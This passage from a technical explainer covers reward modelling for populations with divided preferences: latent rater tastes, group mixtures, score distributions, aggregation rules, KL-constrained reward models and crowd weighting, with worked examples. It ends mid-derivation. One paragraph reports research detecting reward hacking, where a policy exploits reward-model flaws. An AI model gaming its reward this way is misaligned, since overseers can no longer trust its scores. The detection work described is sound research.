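Suppose 100 raters split 80 to 20 on every pair of replies. The 20 who dissent may be the same people each time or different people. The estimated share who would accept each reply is the same in both cases, but a minority with its own taste exists only if the same people keep dissenting. If a dataset records who made each judgement, researchers can tell the two cases apart, and a reward model trained on such data can represent several tastes at once. A developer who wants one model for everyone must still choose how to reduce those tastes to a single reward, however good the reward model is.

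### A latent taste for each rater

A latent variable is something a model infers from data because nobody observes it directly, such as a rater's taste. Take the choice between gentle and blunt replies again. Suppose 80% of people prefer gentle replies, 20% prefer blunt ones, and everyone follows their taste 90% of the time. Before a new rater has judged anything, the odds that they prefer blunt replies are 1 to 4. One blunt choice multiplies the odds by 9, which raises the probability from 20% to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%. The predicted chance that the rater's next choice is blunt rises from 26% at the start to 65% after one blunt choice and 86% after two. A reliability model such as Crowd-BT would have treated the same choices as a sign of carelessness.

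Real tastes do not fall into two known types, and the exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, approximate it with neural networks. An encoder reads several comparisons by the same rater and outputs a normal distribution over *z*, a short list of numbers that represents the rater's taste. A reward model then scores each reply given *z*. For a rater *j* with comparisons *D_j*, training maximises

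$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_j)}\Big[\sum_{D_j} \ln \sigma\big(r(y_w, z) - r(y_l, z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_j)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *q* is the encoder's output and *p*(*z*) is the prior over tastes. The sum is higher when the model predicts the rater's choices well. The KL term, which is separate from the penalty on the policy, lowers the sum when the encoder's output departs from the prior. Suppose *z* is one number with a standard normal prior, and the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The KL term then subtracts 0.82. If knowing *z* turns two coin-flip predictions into near certainties, the improvement adds about 2 ln 2, or 1.39, which is more than the KL term subtracts. Improving only one prediction this way would add about 0.69, which is less than the KL term subtracts.

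If a person's data rarely improves the model's predictions enough to outweigh the KL penalty, the encoder can end up returning the prior for everyone. The model is then no better than one that pools everyone's preferences. This is called posterior collapse. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, observed it in simulated control tasks with many possible states and long sequences of actions.

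Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters. In their Pets dataset, two simulated users agree on the best and worst of four animals and disagree on the order of the other two. In their versions of UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores replies on four attributes, each simulated user prefers the reply with the higher score on one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. These are the percentages of choices that each reward model predicted correctly:

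| Dataset | Pooled Bradley–Terry | Distribution of scores | Latent taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Pets, pairs that divide the users | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four kinds of user | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user, larger model | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |

The pooled model did poorly on UltraFeedback partly because the researchers removed pairs on which all the simulated users agreed. With two kinds of user, the two disagree on every remaining pair, so a model without information about who is choosing can hardly do better than chance. Real data would contain many pairs on which users agree, so the gain over the pooled model would be smaller, as it was on the full Pets dataset.

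The method personalises a model using a new user's answers to two to eight questions from a fixed list. It still beat the alternatives when a quarter of the answers were wrong. When half were wrong, so that the answers carried no information, it did about as well as the pooled model. In the control tasks, it performed equally well with half as many questions when it asked the most informative ones.

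The scale of the inferred rewards also varied widely from one taste to another, which caused a problem during reinforcement learning. If a simulated rater's choices are always consistent, any large reward gap fits them about equally well. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the average probability that a rater with that taste would prefer the outcome to others in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1, and is in effect a Borda score for a single taste. In a simulated maze where users wanted the agent to reach different goals, policies trained this way did nearly as well as one that was given each user's goal. A policy trained on the pooled reward went to a place that no user wanted.

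### Sorting raters into groups

A mixture model assumes a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit one with a version of the expectation–maximisation algorithm that Dawid and Skene used for error rates. It repeats two steps:

1. Put each rater in the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices taken together.
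2. Retrain each group's reward model on its members' choices.

Taking a rater's choices together makes even weak patterns clear. In the example with gentle and blunt replies, a member of the blunt group is 9⁴, or 6,561, times more likely than a member of the gentle group to pick the blunt reply in seven of ten pairs. The developer must know which choices came from the same person and how many groups to look for, but not who belongs to which group. In a test with 60 raters simulated by GPT-4 and split evenly between two groups, the algorithm had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

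A pooled reward model that ignores the groups fits the minority worse as the minority shrinks. When the two groups were equal in size, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues also state that a single reward's error for each group must be at least proportional to that group's average distance from the others. This bound can hold for two groups but fails for three. If three equal groups prefer A to B 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, the pooled share is 50%, and a single reward fits the middle group exactly.

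Having found the groups, they train one policy for the group that is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big(\min_u\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r_u(x,y)]\Big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy in that group's favour. On one dataset, the resulting policy beat the original model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward learned from data with ten raters in the first group for every one in the second beat the original model 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively.

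The paper reports average relative gains of more than 16%, and more than 33% for minorities. These figures match the results only for this dataset at the 10-to-1 ratio. Across all three datasets at that ratio, I get averages of 13% and 26%. GPT-4 judged responses to 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

A smaller experiment used film reviews, with 80% of the preference data favouring positive sentiment and 20% favouring short text. The single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the worst-off rule produced reviews that were positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when one group can gain only at the other's expense.

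### A distribution of scores for each reply

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to detect hidden conflicts, works without rater identities. Its score distributions are either normal or a set of probabilities for evenly spaced values. In the normal version, with mean μ and standard deviation *s* for each reply, the predicted preference is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

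where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The model can learn that a reply divides people, but not who likes it.

The formula also draws the two scores independently, as if they came from different people. Suppose half the raters score A at 10 and B at 9, and the other half score A at 0 and B at −1. Everyone prefers A, yet independent draws would favour A only 75% of the time. To match the unanimous choices, both fitted distributions have to be narrower than the real spread of scores. A wide fitted distribution is therefore a sign that people compare replies differently, and it does not capture differences in how generously they score overall.

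In the jailbreak test, both versions that predict a distribution preferred the harmful reply more often than the ordinary pooled model did. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this. For the version that predicts a normal distribution, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, but accuracy on helpfulness also fell by two percentage points.

### Uncertainty that more data removes

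A wide range of scores can mean that the model has seen too little data or that people differ. Suppose 80% of people score a reply at +1 and 20% at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation between people is 0.8. Adding raters reduces the standard error of the estimated mean, from 0.08 with 100 raters to 0.008 with 10,000, but the standard deviation between people stays at 0.8.

Distributional preference learning estimates only the spread that would remain with unlimited data, so its distributions need not narrow as judgements accumulate. A developer who mistakes this spread for a lack of data will collect more judgements and learn little. The opposite mistake is to treat an unfamiliar reply as divisive and avoid it, when a few more judgements might have shown that everyone likes it.

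The latent-taste model separates uncertainty about one rater's taste from differences between raters. As a rater answers more questions, the encoder's distribution for that rater tends to narrow, but the distributions for raters with different tastes stay far apart. If the distribution for a particular user is still wide, that user can be asked another question.

### Why comparisons leave the spread undetermined

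A normal distribution has a mean and a standard deviation, but each pair of replies gives only one number, the share of people who prefer one reply to the other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every predicted share unchanged. For example, a gap of 1 between the means with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 predicts that 84% of people prefer the reply with the higher mean, and so does a gap of 10 with standard deviations of 6 and 8.

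A change that applies equally to every reply affects how the reward weighs against the KL penalty, but not which reply has the best low quantile. Because raters compare replies to the same prompt, the scale could differ between prompts, so a reply with a larger standard deviation is not necessarily more controversial.

With only two replies, the data don't determine how a cautious developer should rank them. Suppose 84% of people prefer reply A to reply B. Two different models fit this result. In the first, A's reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and B's is exactly 0. In the second, A's reward is exactly 1, and B's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 1% quantiles are −1.33 for A and 0 for B under the first model, but 1 for A and −2.33 for B under the second. A cautious developer would choose B under the first model and A under the second. Even after fixing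 the zero and the scale, a prompt needs at least four replies, compared in every pair, to give as many preference shares as there are unknown means and standard deviations. A neural network also learns from similar replies to other prompts, but how much this helps depends on how well the network generalises.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with anchor labels, which record whether a reply's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the probabilities of exceeding them are *q*₁ and *q*₂, then

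$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84% of people find a reply at least acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If 69% find it at least acceptable and 50% find it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

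Training combines the ordinary preference loss with a second loss for predicting whether each reply falls below, between or above the thresholds. Fang and colleagues report that this improves both reward models and trained policies on four datasets with divided preferences. However, their anchors came from existing reward models and language-model judges, which score each reply and compare the score with the thresholds. Such labels can set the scale, but they don't show how many people would find a reply good. Estimating that would require anchor judgements from several people per reply.

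### Average, low quantile or worst-off group

Suppose a reward model has found two groups, with 90% and 10% of the population, and estimated their scores for three replies. Bold marks the reply that each rule chooses:

| Reply | Larger group (90%) | Smaller group (10%) | Average | 20% quantile | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 30 | **6.6** | 4 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 6.3 | **7** | 0 |
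| C | 5 | 6 | 5.1 | 5 | **5** |

A has the highest average score because the smaller group gains so much from it. The 20% quantile is the score of the person one-fifth of the way up from the least satisfied. Here that person is always in the larger group, so maximising this quantile selects that group's favourite, B. A pooled Bradley–Terry model would also rank B first, since 90% of people prefer it to each alternative. The worst-off rule selects C because neither group scores it below 5.

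A 5% quantile would also pick C. Here a low quantile protects the minority only if the minority's share of the population is larger than the quantile. Approximating the scores with a normal distribution adds another distortion. Nobody scores A below 4, but a normal distribution with A's mean of 6.6 and standard deviation of 7.8 has a 5% quantile of −6.2. The approximation penalises A because very high scores from a few people increase the standard deviation.

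The worst-off rule also gives a different result for a whole policy. MaxMin-RLHF compares each group's expected reward, so without a KL penalty it would never choose C in this example. Choosing B 79% of the time and A 21% gives both groups an expected reward of about 6.4. The smaller group does well on average, but most of its members' requests still get a reply they score at 0.

All these numbers depend on where each group's scale starts. Adding 10 to all the smaller group's scores makes them 40, 10 and 16 but changes none of its members' choices. The average still favours A, but the worst-off rule now favours B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rule must be a weighted sum plus a constant if it combines the groups' rewards for one reply at a time and its ranking does not depend on these arbitrary starting points.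 This excludes the worst-off rule. The paper recommends the plain average, because other weights would count some people more than others.

A developer could keep the worst-off rule by choosing a zero point for each group's scores, such as the group's average score for replies from the reference policy. The worst-off group would then be the one that gains least from training. This may be a reasonable definition, but comparisons cannot show that it is the right one.

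Averaging people's rewards gives more weight to those who choose consistently. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two options is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Someone who always chooses the same way therefore gets larger gaps than someone who wavers, even if the second person cares more about the outcome.

### When the average reward can be learned

Even a developer who wants the average reward may be unable to learn it, because populations with different averages can look the same in anonymous comparisons. For example, 60% of judgements could favour A over B in both a uniform population and a divided one. In the uniform population, everyone picks A 60% of the time, so everyone has a reward gap of 0.41 in A's favour. In the divided population, 80% of people pick A 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10, and the other 20% pick B 99.9% of the time, a gap of −6.9. The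 average gap in the divided population is −0.50, so B has the higher average reward there.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any preference model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with reward, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons how options rank by average reward. This extends a similar result by Siththaranjan and colleagues. In one proof, Shirali and colleagues make most of the population indifferent and multiply everyone else's rewards to keep the average the same. The choices then approach an even split, which contains no information about the ranking.

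Two judgements from the same person help distinguish the two populations. In the uniform population, a random rater who judges A and B twice picks A both times with probability 0.6², or 36%. In the divided population, the probability is 0.8 × 0.75², or 45%. Raters don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on pairs of different judgements by the same rater can estimate these probabilities.

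Shirali and colleagues use them to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO acts as if everyone had the average reward gap. The corrected version adds a term for how much the gap varies between people. It is still an approximation that uses only the variance, so a small group with extreme preferences can make it inaccurate.

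If every type of rater judges every pair, a direct method can learn the best policy exactly, given enough data. Suppose there are two types, with reward gaps of +2 and −1 between A and B. Both pick A with probability 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.237, and both pick B with probability 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.087. The ratio of these probabilities is *e*, or 2.72, and its logarithm is 1, the sum of the two gaps. We can therefore calculate the total gap from the odds among unanimous judgements, then divide by the number of types to get the average.

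This method ignores every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct training loss that learns the right policy must also ignore these pairs, provided the loss depends on the replies only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. If ten types were all indifferent between two replies, they would all pick the same one only about 0.2% of the time. Using the pairs on which they disagree requires a separate reward model for each type, which takes more training and storage.

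### Tastes from anonymous feedback

Kalra and colleagues infer tastes from a crowd without knowing who gave which judgement. Their tasks include simulated driving, where users may care about speed, keeping to the right-hand lane or avoiding collisions. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network to represent each sequence of behaviour as a vector, without using the preference judgements.
2. For every comparison, subtract the rejected sequence's vector from the preferred one's.
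3. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary, and keep both ends of each direction, such as faster and slower.
4. Ask a new user some questions, and give more weight to the directions that predict the user's answers.

The weighted directions give a reward for that user, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on it. Kalra and colleagues report that their method predicts new users' preferences more accurately than variational preference learning and takes much less computation to train. It also accepts any number of answers, whereas the encoder in variational preference learning needs a fixed number.

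This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the method never estimates the crowd's average reward. The crowd's judgements may contribute little. Reversing a judgement only flips the sign of its difference vector, and principal component analysis treats a vector and its opposite alike, except when it subtracts the overall mean. The directions therefore mostly describe how the behaviours differ, and the new user's own answers show which differences that user prefers. This is enough to personalise a policy, but a developer computing an average would also need to know how many people hold each taste, which the method cannot estimate.

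### Personal rewards and shared decisions

If a system can infer each user's taste, it may not need to combine them. An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how much combining can cost. Three equally common types of user score summaries of different lengths:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
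| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

A pooled model ranks the medium-length summary highest, even though it has the lowest average score. The best single length averages 1.33, and giving each user their favourite length would raise the average to 3.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that aggregation serves an average user who may not exist. The problem grows with the number of ways people differ. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of three independent questions, such as formality, detail and directness, only 22% are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea also sees personalisation as benefiting minorities without harming the majority, and cites improvements of 15–30% on a benchmark of personalised language tasks.

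However, some studies have found that ordinary shared models do as well as personalised ones, or better, as Kang (2026) notes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. Kang's explanation is that a system can learn individual rewards efficiently only if its users are diverse enough that, between them, they care about every hidden feature of a reply that could change which reply is best. If nobody in the data cares much about directness, for instance, the system has little evidence about which replies are direct.

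Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy is necessary when the system cannot tell what type of user it is serving, and may be preferable when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A user who has not yet answered any questions gets a reply based on the prior, which summarises the population. Personalisation avoids disadvantaging the majority only if each reply affects nobody but the person who asked for it.

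Gârbacea accepts part of this and proposes bounded personalisation, in which individual tastes shape the replies within safety limits that apply to everyone. She lists filter bubbles and psychological manipulation among the risks these limits should control. But people disagree about safety too, so someone still has to combine their views to set the limits, and must again choose between the average and the worst-off group.

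## A KL penalty inside the reward model

Inferring separate tastes requires extra information, such as rater identities or several answers from each person. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, by Xue and colleagues, does not use this information. It keeps one reward for everyone and tries to stop contradictory judgements from destabilising that reward. Its KL penalty constrains the reward model instead of the policy.

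As the agents in the paper learn, raters periodically compare new pairs of clips. The reward model then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the policy trains on the new rewards. When judgements contradict each other, an update can greatly change the reward for the same behaviour, and the policy then has to optimise for a different goal. Xue and colleagues found that this inconsistency over time makes policies collapse.

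### From a behaviour to a reward

An ordinary reward model for a simulated robot turns a state *s* and an action *a* directly into a number. Here an encoder first maps them to a Gaussian distribution over a latent vector *z*, and a decoder then turns a sample of *z* into a reward. The loss is

$$L = \phi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid s,a)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big] + L_{\mathrm{BT}}$$

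where *r*(*z*) is a fixed standard normal distribution, *L*_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, and φ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Poddar and colleagues use a loss of the same form for their latent-taste model, but their *z* describes a rater. Here *z* describes a behaviour, and the reward model has no information about who made each judgement.

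For one latent dimension, an encoding with mean μ and standard deviation *s* has a KL divergence of ½(μ² + *s*² − 1 − ln *s*²) from the standard normal. The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, but if every input gets this encoding, the decoder cannot distinguish between them. To give two behaviours reliably different rewards, the encoder has to move their means apart or narrow their distributions, and either change raises the penalty.

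### How the penalty limits information

The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *X*) measures how much a sample of *z* reveals about the input *X*, which here is the state and action. It is related to the penalty by

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big] = I(Z;X) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

where *p*(*z*) is the average of the encodings over all inputs. The last term cannot be negative, so the average KL divergence is an upper bound on the information that *z* carries. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, used this bound to train neural networks that keep only what they need to predict a label.

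Suppose two equally common inputs have encodings centred on 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each encoding has a KL divergence of 0.82 from the standard normal. The mutual information is 0.63, close to the maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, for two inputs. The remaining 0.19 of the KL divergence comes from the mismatch between the average encoding and the standard normal.

Xue and colleagues describe minimising the KL term as equivalent to minimising mutual information, but their proof shows only that it is an upper bound on mutual information. If the encoder gives every input a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the average KL divergence is 0.5, but the mutual information is zero because *z* doesn't depend on the input.

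### Why the penalty had to be strong

Penalties of this kind usually have small weights. When Alemi and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, the best weights lay between 0.001 and 0.01. Above about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because *z* could no longer carry enough information to distinguish ten digits.

Xue and colleagues found the opposite and needed φ = 100. On a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, raising φ from 1 to 10 and then to 100 increased the true return from around 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600. All six of their tasks showed the same pattern. 100 was the largest value in this comparison, so the results do not show where a stronger penalty would start to do harm.

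The two scales are hard to compare because a digit classifier has to recover the whole answer from one *z*, whereas a preference between clips depends on a sum over many steps. An advantage of 0.03 per step adds up to a reward gap of 1.5 over 50 steps, which predicts that the higher-reward clip will be preferred 82% of the time.

Even so, φ = 100 sets a very tight limit. A reward model that ignores its input has no KL penalty and a Bradley–Terry loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If training does at least this well, φ times the average KL divergence cannot exceed 0.69. At φ = 100, the average divergence must be below 0.007, so *z* carries at most roughly 0.01 bits about each state and action.

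The paper's explanation is that a strong penalty keeps the rewards within a narrower range. Predicted rewards on the cheetah task ran from −0.6 to 0.15 at φ = 1 and from −0.5 to 0 at φ = 100, where only very good behaviour scored high. But multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so a narrower range could help only by making training steadier. The bottleneck may also discard details that the reward model would otherwise use to fit contradictory judgements.

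Xue and colleagues also say that the fixed distribution guides the encoder in a fixed direction throughout training, which seems too strong. A mean of 1 and a mean of −1 have the same KL divergence, so the penalty does not indicate which behaviours deserve high rewards. It can limit how far apart the encodings lie, which may be enough to reduce the swings between updates.

### Weighting reward models by their KL divergence

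To reduce the influence of outlying judgements, the method trains several reward models and combines their predictions. The weight of model *i* for a given input is

$$G_i = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{KL}_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{KL}_j)}$$

where KL_*i* is the divergence of that model's encoding from the standard normal. The reasoning is that a model with no information about an input will return the standard normal, so a large divergence indicates confidence.

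Suppose two models encode the same state and action with a standard deviation of 1. The first has a mean of 2 and predicts a reward of 0.8, and the second has a mean of 1 and predicts 0.2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2 | 0.5 |
| exp(KL) | 7.39 | 1.65 |
| Weight | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Predicted reward | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The combined reward is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. The weights depend only on the difference between the divergences. A difference of 5 would give the first model more than 99% of the weight.

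### Tests with simulated raters

Xue and colleagues added their reward model to PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from preferences. They tested it on three movement tasks (a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot) and three tasks for a robot arm (pressing a button, hammering, and sweeping an object into a hole), with five runs of each. One hundred simulated raters supplied the judgements. Each rater chose between clips according to the environment's true reward, but with four kinds of imperfection:

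- **Randomness.** A coefficient like the *k* of Jeon and colleagues determines how reliably the rater picks the better clip.
- **Short-sightedness.** A discount factor γ gives earlier steps in a clip less weight than later ones.
- **Mistakes.** With some probability, the rater's choice flips.
- **Indifference.** If the two clips' rewards differ by less than a threshold, the rater calls them equal.

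Short-sightedness makes raters disagree consistently, even though they all start from the same reward. Suppose clip A has rewards of 3, 0 and 0 over three steps, and clip B has 0, 0 and 2. With *k* = 1, a rater who weights all steps equally compares 3 with 2 and picks A 73% of the time. A rater with γ = 0.5 compares 0.75 with 2 and picks A only 22% of the time.

Because the true reward was known, the researchers could measure how well each policy performed. Their benchmark was PEBBLE trained by a single perfect rater. On the walking task, the benchmark scored about 1,000 and the new method nearly matched it, while PEBBLE trained by the imperfect crowd scored about half as much. The new method also came close to the benchmark on the cheetah task. PEBBLE could not learn a workable gait for the four-legged robot from the crowd, but the new method reached near-optimal performance. With the robot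 arm, the new method recovered almost all of the performance PEBBLE lost when trained by the crowd on button pressing and hammering, and some of it on sweeping.

On the walking task, a single reward model did clearly worse than an ensemble, and a plain average of the ensemble's predictions led to severe fluctuations that the KL weights largely avoided.

On the cheetah task, the researchers also varied the number of raters. With one imperfect rater, both PEBBLE and the new method fell short of the benchmark. The new method had a clear advantage with ten raters and a larger one with 100. This fits the idea that the method helps with disagreement more than with error in general, although the result for one rater must depend on which imperfections that rater has.

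### Does a large KL divergence indicate confidence?

The earlier example, in which every input has the same encoding with a mean of 1, already shows that an encoder can have a large KL divergence and no information. A more practical worry is that the divergence may be large because an input is unusual. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, used the same kind of divergence as a warning sign. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothing, then checked whether the divergence could pick out its mistakes and pictures unlike those in its training data. For comparison they used entropy, which is high when the network spreads its prediction over several classes. The figures are the chance that the measure is higher for a mistake or an unfamiliar picture than for an ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing:

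| To be detected | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The network's mistakes | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Random noise | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Clothes flipped left to right | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Clothes upside down | 86.4% | 89.7% |

A large divergence was thus a sign that a picture was unfamiliar and, less reliably, that the network had misclassified it. The divergence also differed from the network's confidence in individual cases. The network was certain that one picture showed a handbag, but the divergence was high because the bag had an unusually long handle. Other pictures had a low divergence even though the network was split between two classes.

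This does not directly refute the ensemble rule. Alemi and colleagues measured divergence from a distribution the network had learned from its data, so familiar pictures could have low values wherever they lay in the latent space. With a fixed standard normal, an encoder has to move even a familiar input away from the centre to mark it as good or bad. They also compared different inputs to one network, whereas the ensemble rule compares different networks on one input.

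Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, put a similar bottleneck, with a fixed normal distribution, into reward models for language models. They looked for reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. For each reply, they measured how far its encoding lay from those of replies the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. Across four language models, the replies that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further away than normal ones.

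Miao and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward. In one comparison using Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the penalty on 39% of harmlessness prompts and the one trained without it on 16%, with ties on the rest. On helpfulness prompts the margin was only 28% to 24%. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, adjusts for how much ordinary replies vary in each direction, so it differs from the divergence in the ensemble rule. But they distrust encodings far from the usual ones, while the ensemble rule gives them more weight.

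The strength of the penalty makes this problem worse. If the average divergence is below 0.007, the weights for most inputs are almost equal. Two models with divergences of 0.002 and 0.012 would get weights of 49.8% and 50.2%. The rule can differ much from a plain average only on inputs with a divergence far above the average. Some of these inputs may show rare behaviours that the encoder has correctly marked as very good. Others may show behaviours that the policy has just discovered and no rater has judged, and there the rule would favour whichever model has the largest divergence.

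The steadier training on the walking task shows that the weights can help, but not that they measure confidence. A direct test would check whether models with larger divergences predict new judgements more accurately.

### One true reward

Every simulated rater in these experiments judges by the same true reward, though some are careless and some are short-sighted. The tests therefore cover inconsistent judgements but not conflicting values. Xue and colleagues say that they aim to prevent fluctuating rewards and policy collapse, and that their work is separate from methods that try to capture different intentions in a crowd.

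The loss function suggests what would happen if raters did want different things. As in the latent-taste model, a distinction is worth encoding only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty. Compared with predicting 50%, fitting a pair on which everyone agrees can lower the loss by at most 0.69, fitting an 80/20 split by at most 0.19, and fitting a 60/40 split by at most 0.02. If the distinctions are equally common and equally hard to encode, a strong penalty therefore removes the most divisive ones first.

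In the example of gentle and blunt replies, the reward gap of 1.39 would shrink, perhaps to zero. A reward model that gives both replies the same reward no longer pushes the policy towards the majority's choice, which may be better for the minority than a large gap. But it also loses the information that 80% of people want one reply and 20% want the other.

### What Crowd-PrefRL infers about raters

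Crowd-PrefRL, which separated runners from jumpers in an earlier example, resolves disagreement before it reaches the reward model. Every rater judges every pair, and the method combines their choices into one judgement per pair, weighting each rater. Chhan and colleagues take the weights from the main pattern in how the raters' choices vary together, which is the leading eigenvector of the choices' covariance matrix.

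The three raters from earlier, with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, are right more often than wrong by margins of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. If their choices are recorded as +1 or −1 and both answers are correct equally often, the covariance between two raters is the product of their margins. This is 0.16 between the first rater and either of the others, and 0.04 between the other two. In a large crowd, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix is approximately proportional to the raters' margins.

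Chhan and colleagues tested this on random crowds of 7, 11 and 15 simulated raters, with 100 crowds of each size. Most raters had error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted judgement was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points, and it beat the best individual rater in nearly all of them. The advantage was larger when raters differed more in reliability.

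The researchers then trained agents on judgements from two crowds of 15. They chose the first crowd because the weighted judgement was about four points more accurate than a majority vote. Agents trained on that crowd's weighted judgements outperformed the majority-vote agents on all three movement tasks, and came close to the results of perfect judgements on two. With the second crowd, where the two methods were about equally accurate, weighting helped very little. The results are averages of ten runs after dropping the best two and the worst two.

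The scores cannot be compared directly with those of Xue and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm and different raters. The methods also need different data. Crowd-PrefRL requires 15 judgements per pair from a crowd of 15, and a record of who made each one. This lets a developer estimate each rater's reliability and look for a minority, as long as the clips still divide people. The latent constraint needs neither identities nor repeated judgements, but it provides no information about individual raters.

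### Real crowds

Both methods were tested only on simulated raters. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used judgements from 100 real people on similar movement tasks. They did not test the latent constraint, but their results suggest that real crowds disagree in ways that random errors do not capture. They compared a single reward model, an ensemble that filters out suspicious judgements, and a mixture of four reward models, or "experts", that share some layers. A small network sets the weight of each expert for each clip.

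| Reward model | Average score on movement tasks | Points lost for each extra 10% of judgements flipped | Change from 10 to 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 77.4 | 6.8 | Sharp fall |
| Filtering ensemble | 67.3 | 2.5 | Smaller fall |
| Four experts | 84.3 | 3.4 | Almost none |

The total number of judgements was the same for 10 raters as for 100, so a lack of data does not explain why the single model got worse. The filter handled random flips best but still performed worse as the number of raters grew. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the additional raters brought different criteria, such as a steady gait or fast forward progress, and not just more errors.

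The mixture of experts still produces one reward per clip, because its weights depend on the clip and not on the rater. It can apply different criteria to different clips, but if two people want opposite things from the same clip, its reward has to be a compromise, as it would be with a single reward model.

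## What the KL penalty on the policy does to a divided population

A reward model can represent the 80/20 split exactly, but the policy trained on it may almost never give the minority's reply. This happens in the last stage of RLHF, when training maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The optimal policy for this objective has a simple formula, so we can work out what happens to the 20% before training.

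### The ideal policy

Suppose the policy could be any probability distribution over replies. At the best one, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise the objective. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the solution from this condition, which requires the quantity

$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

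to be the same for every reply *y*. Solving for π gives

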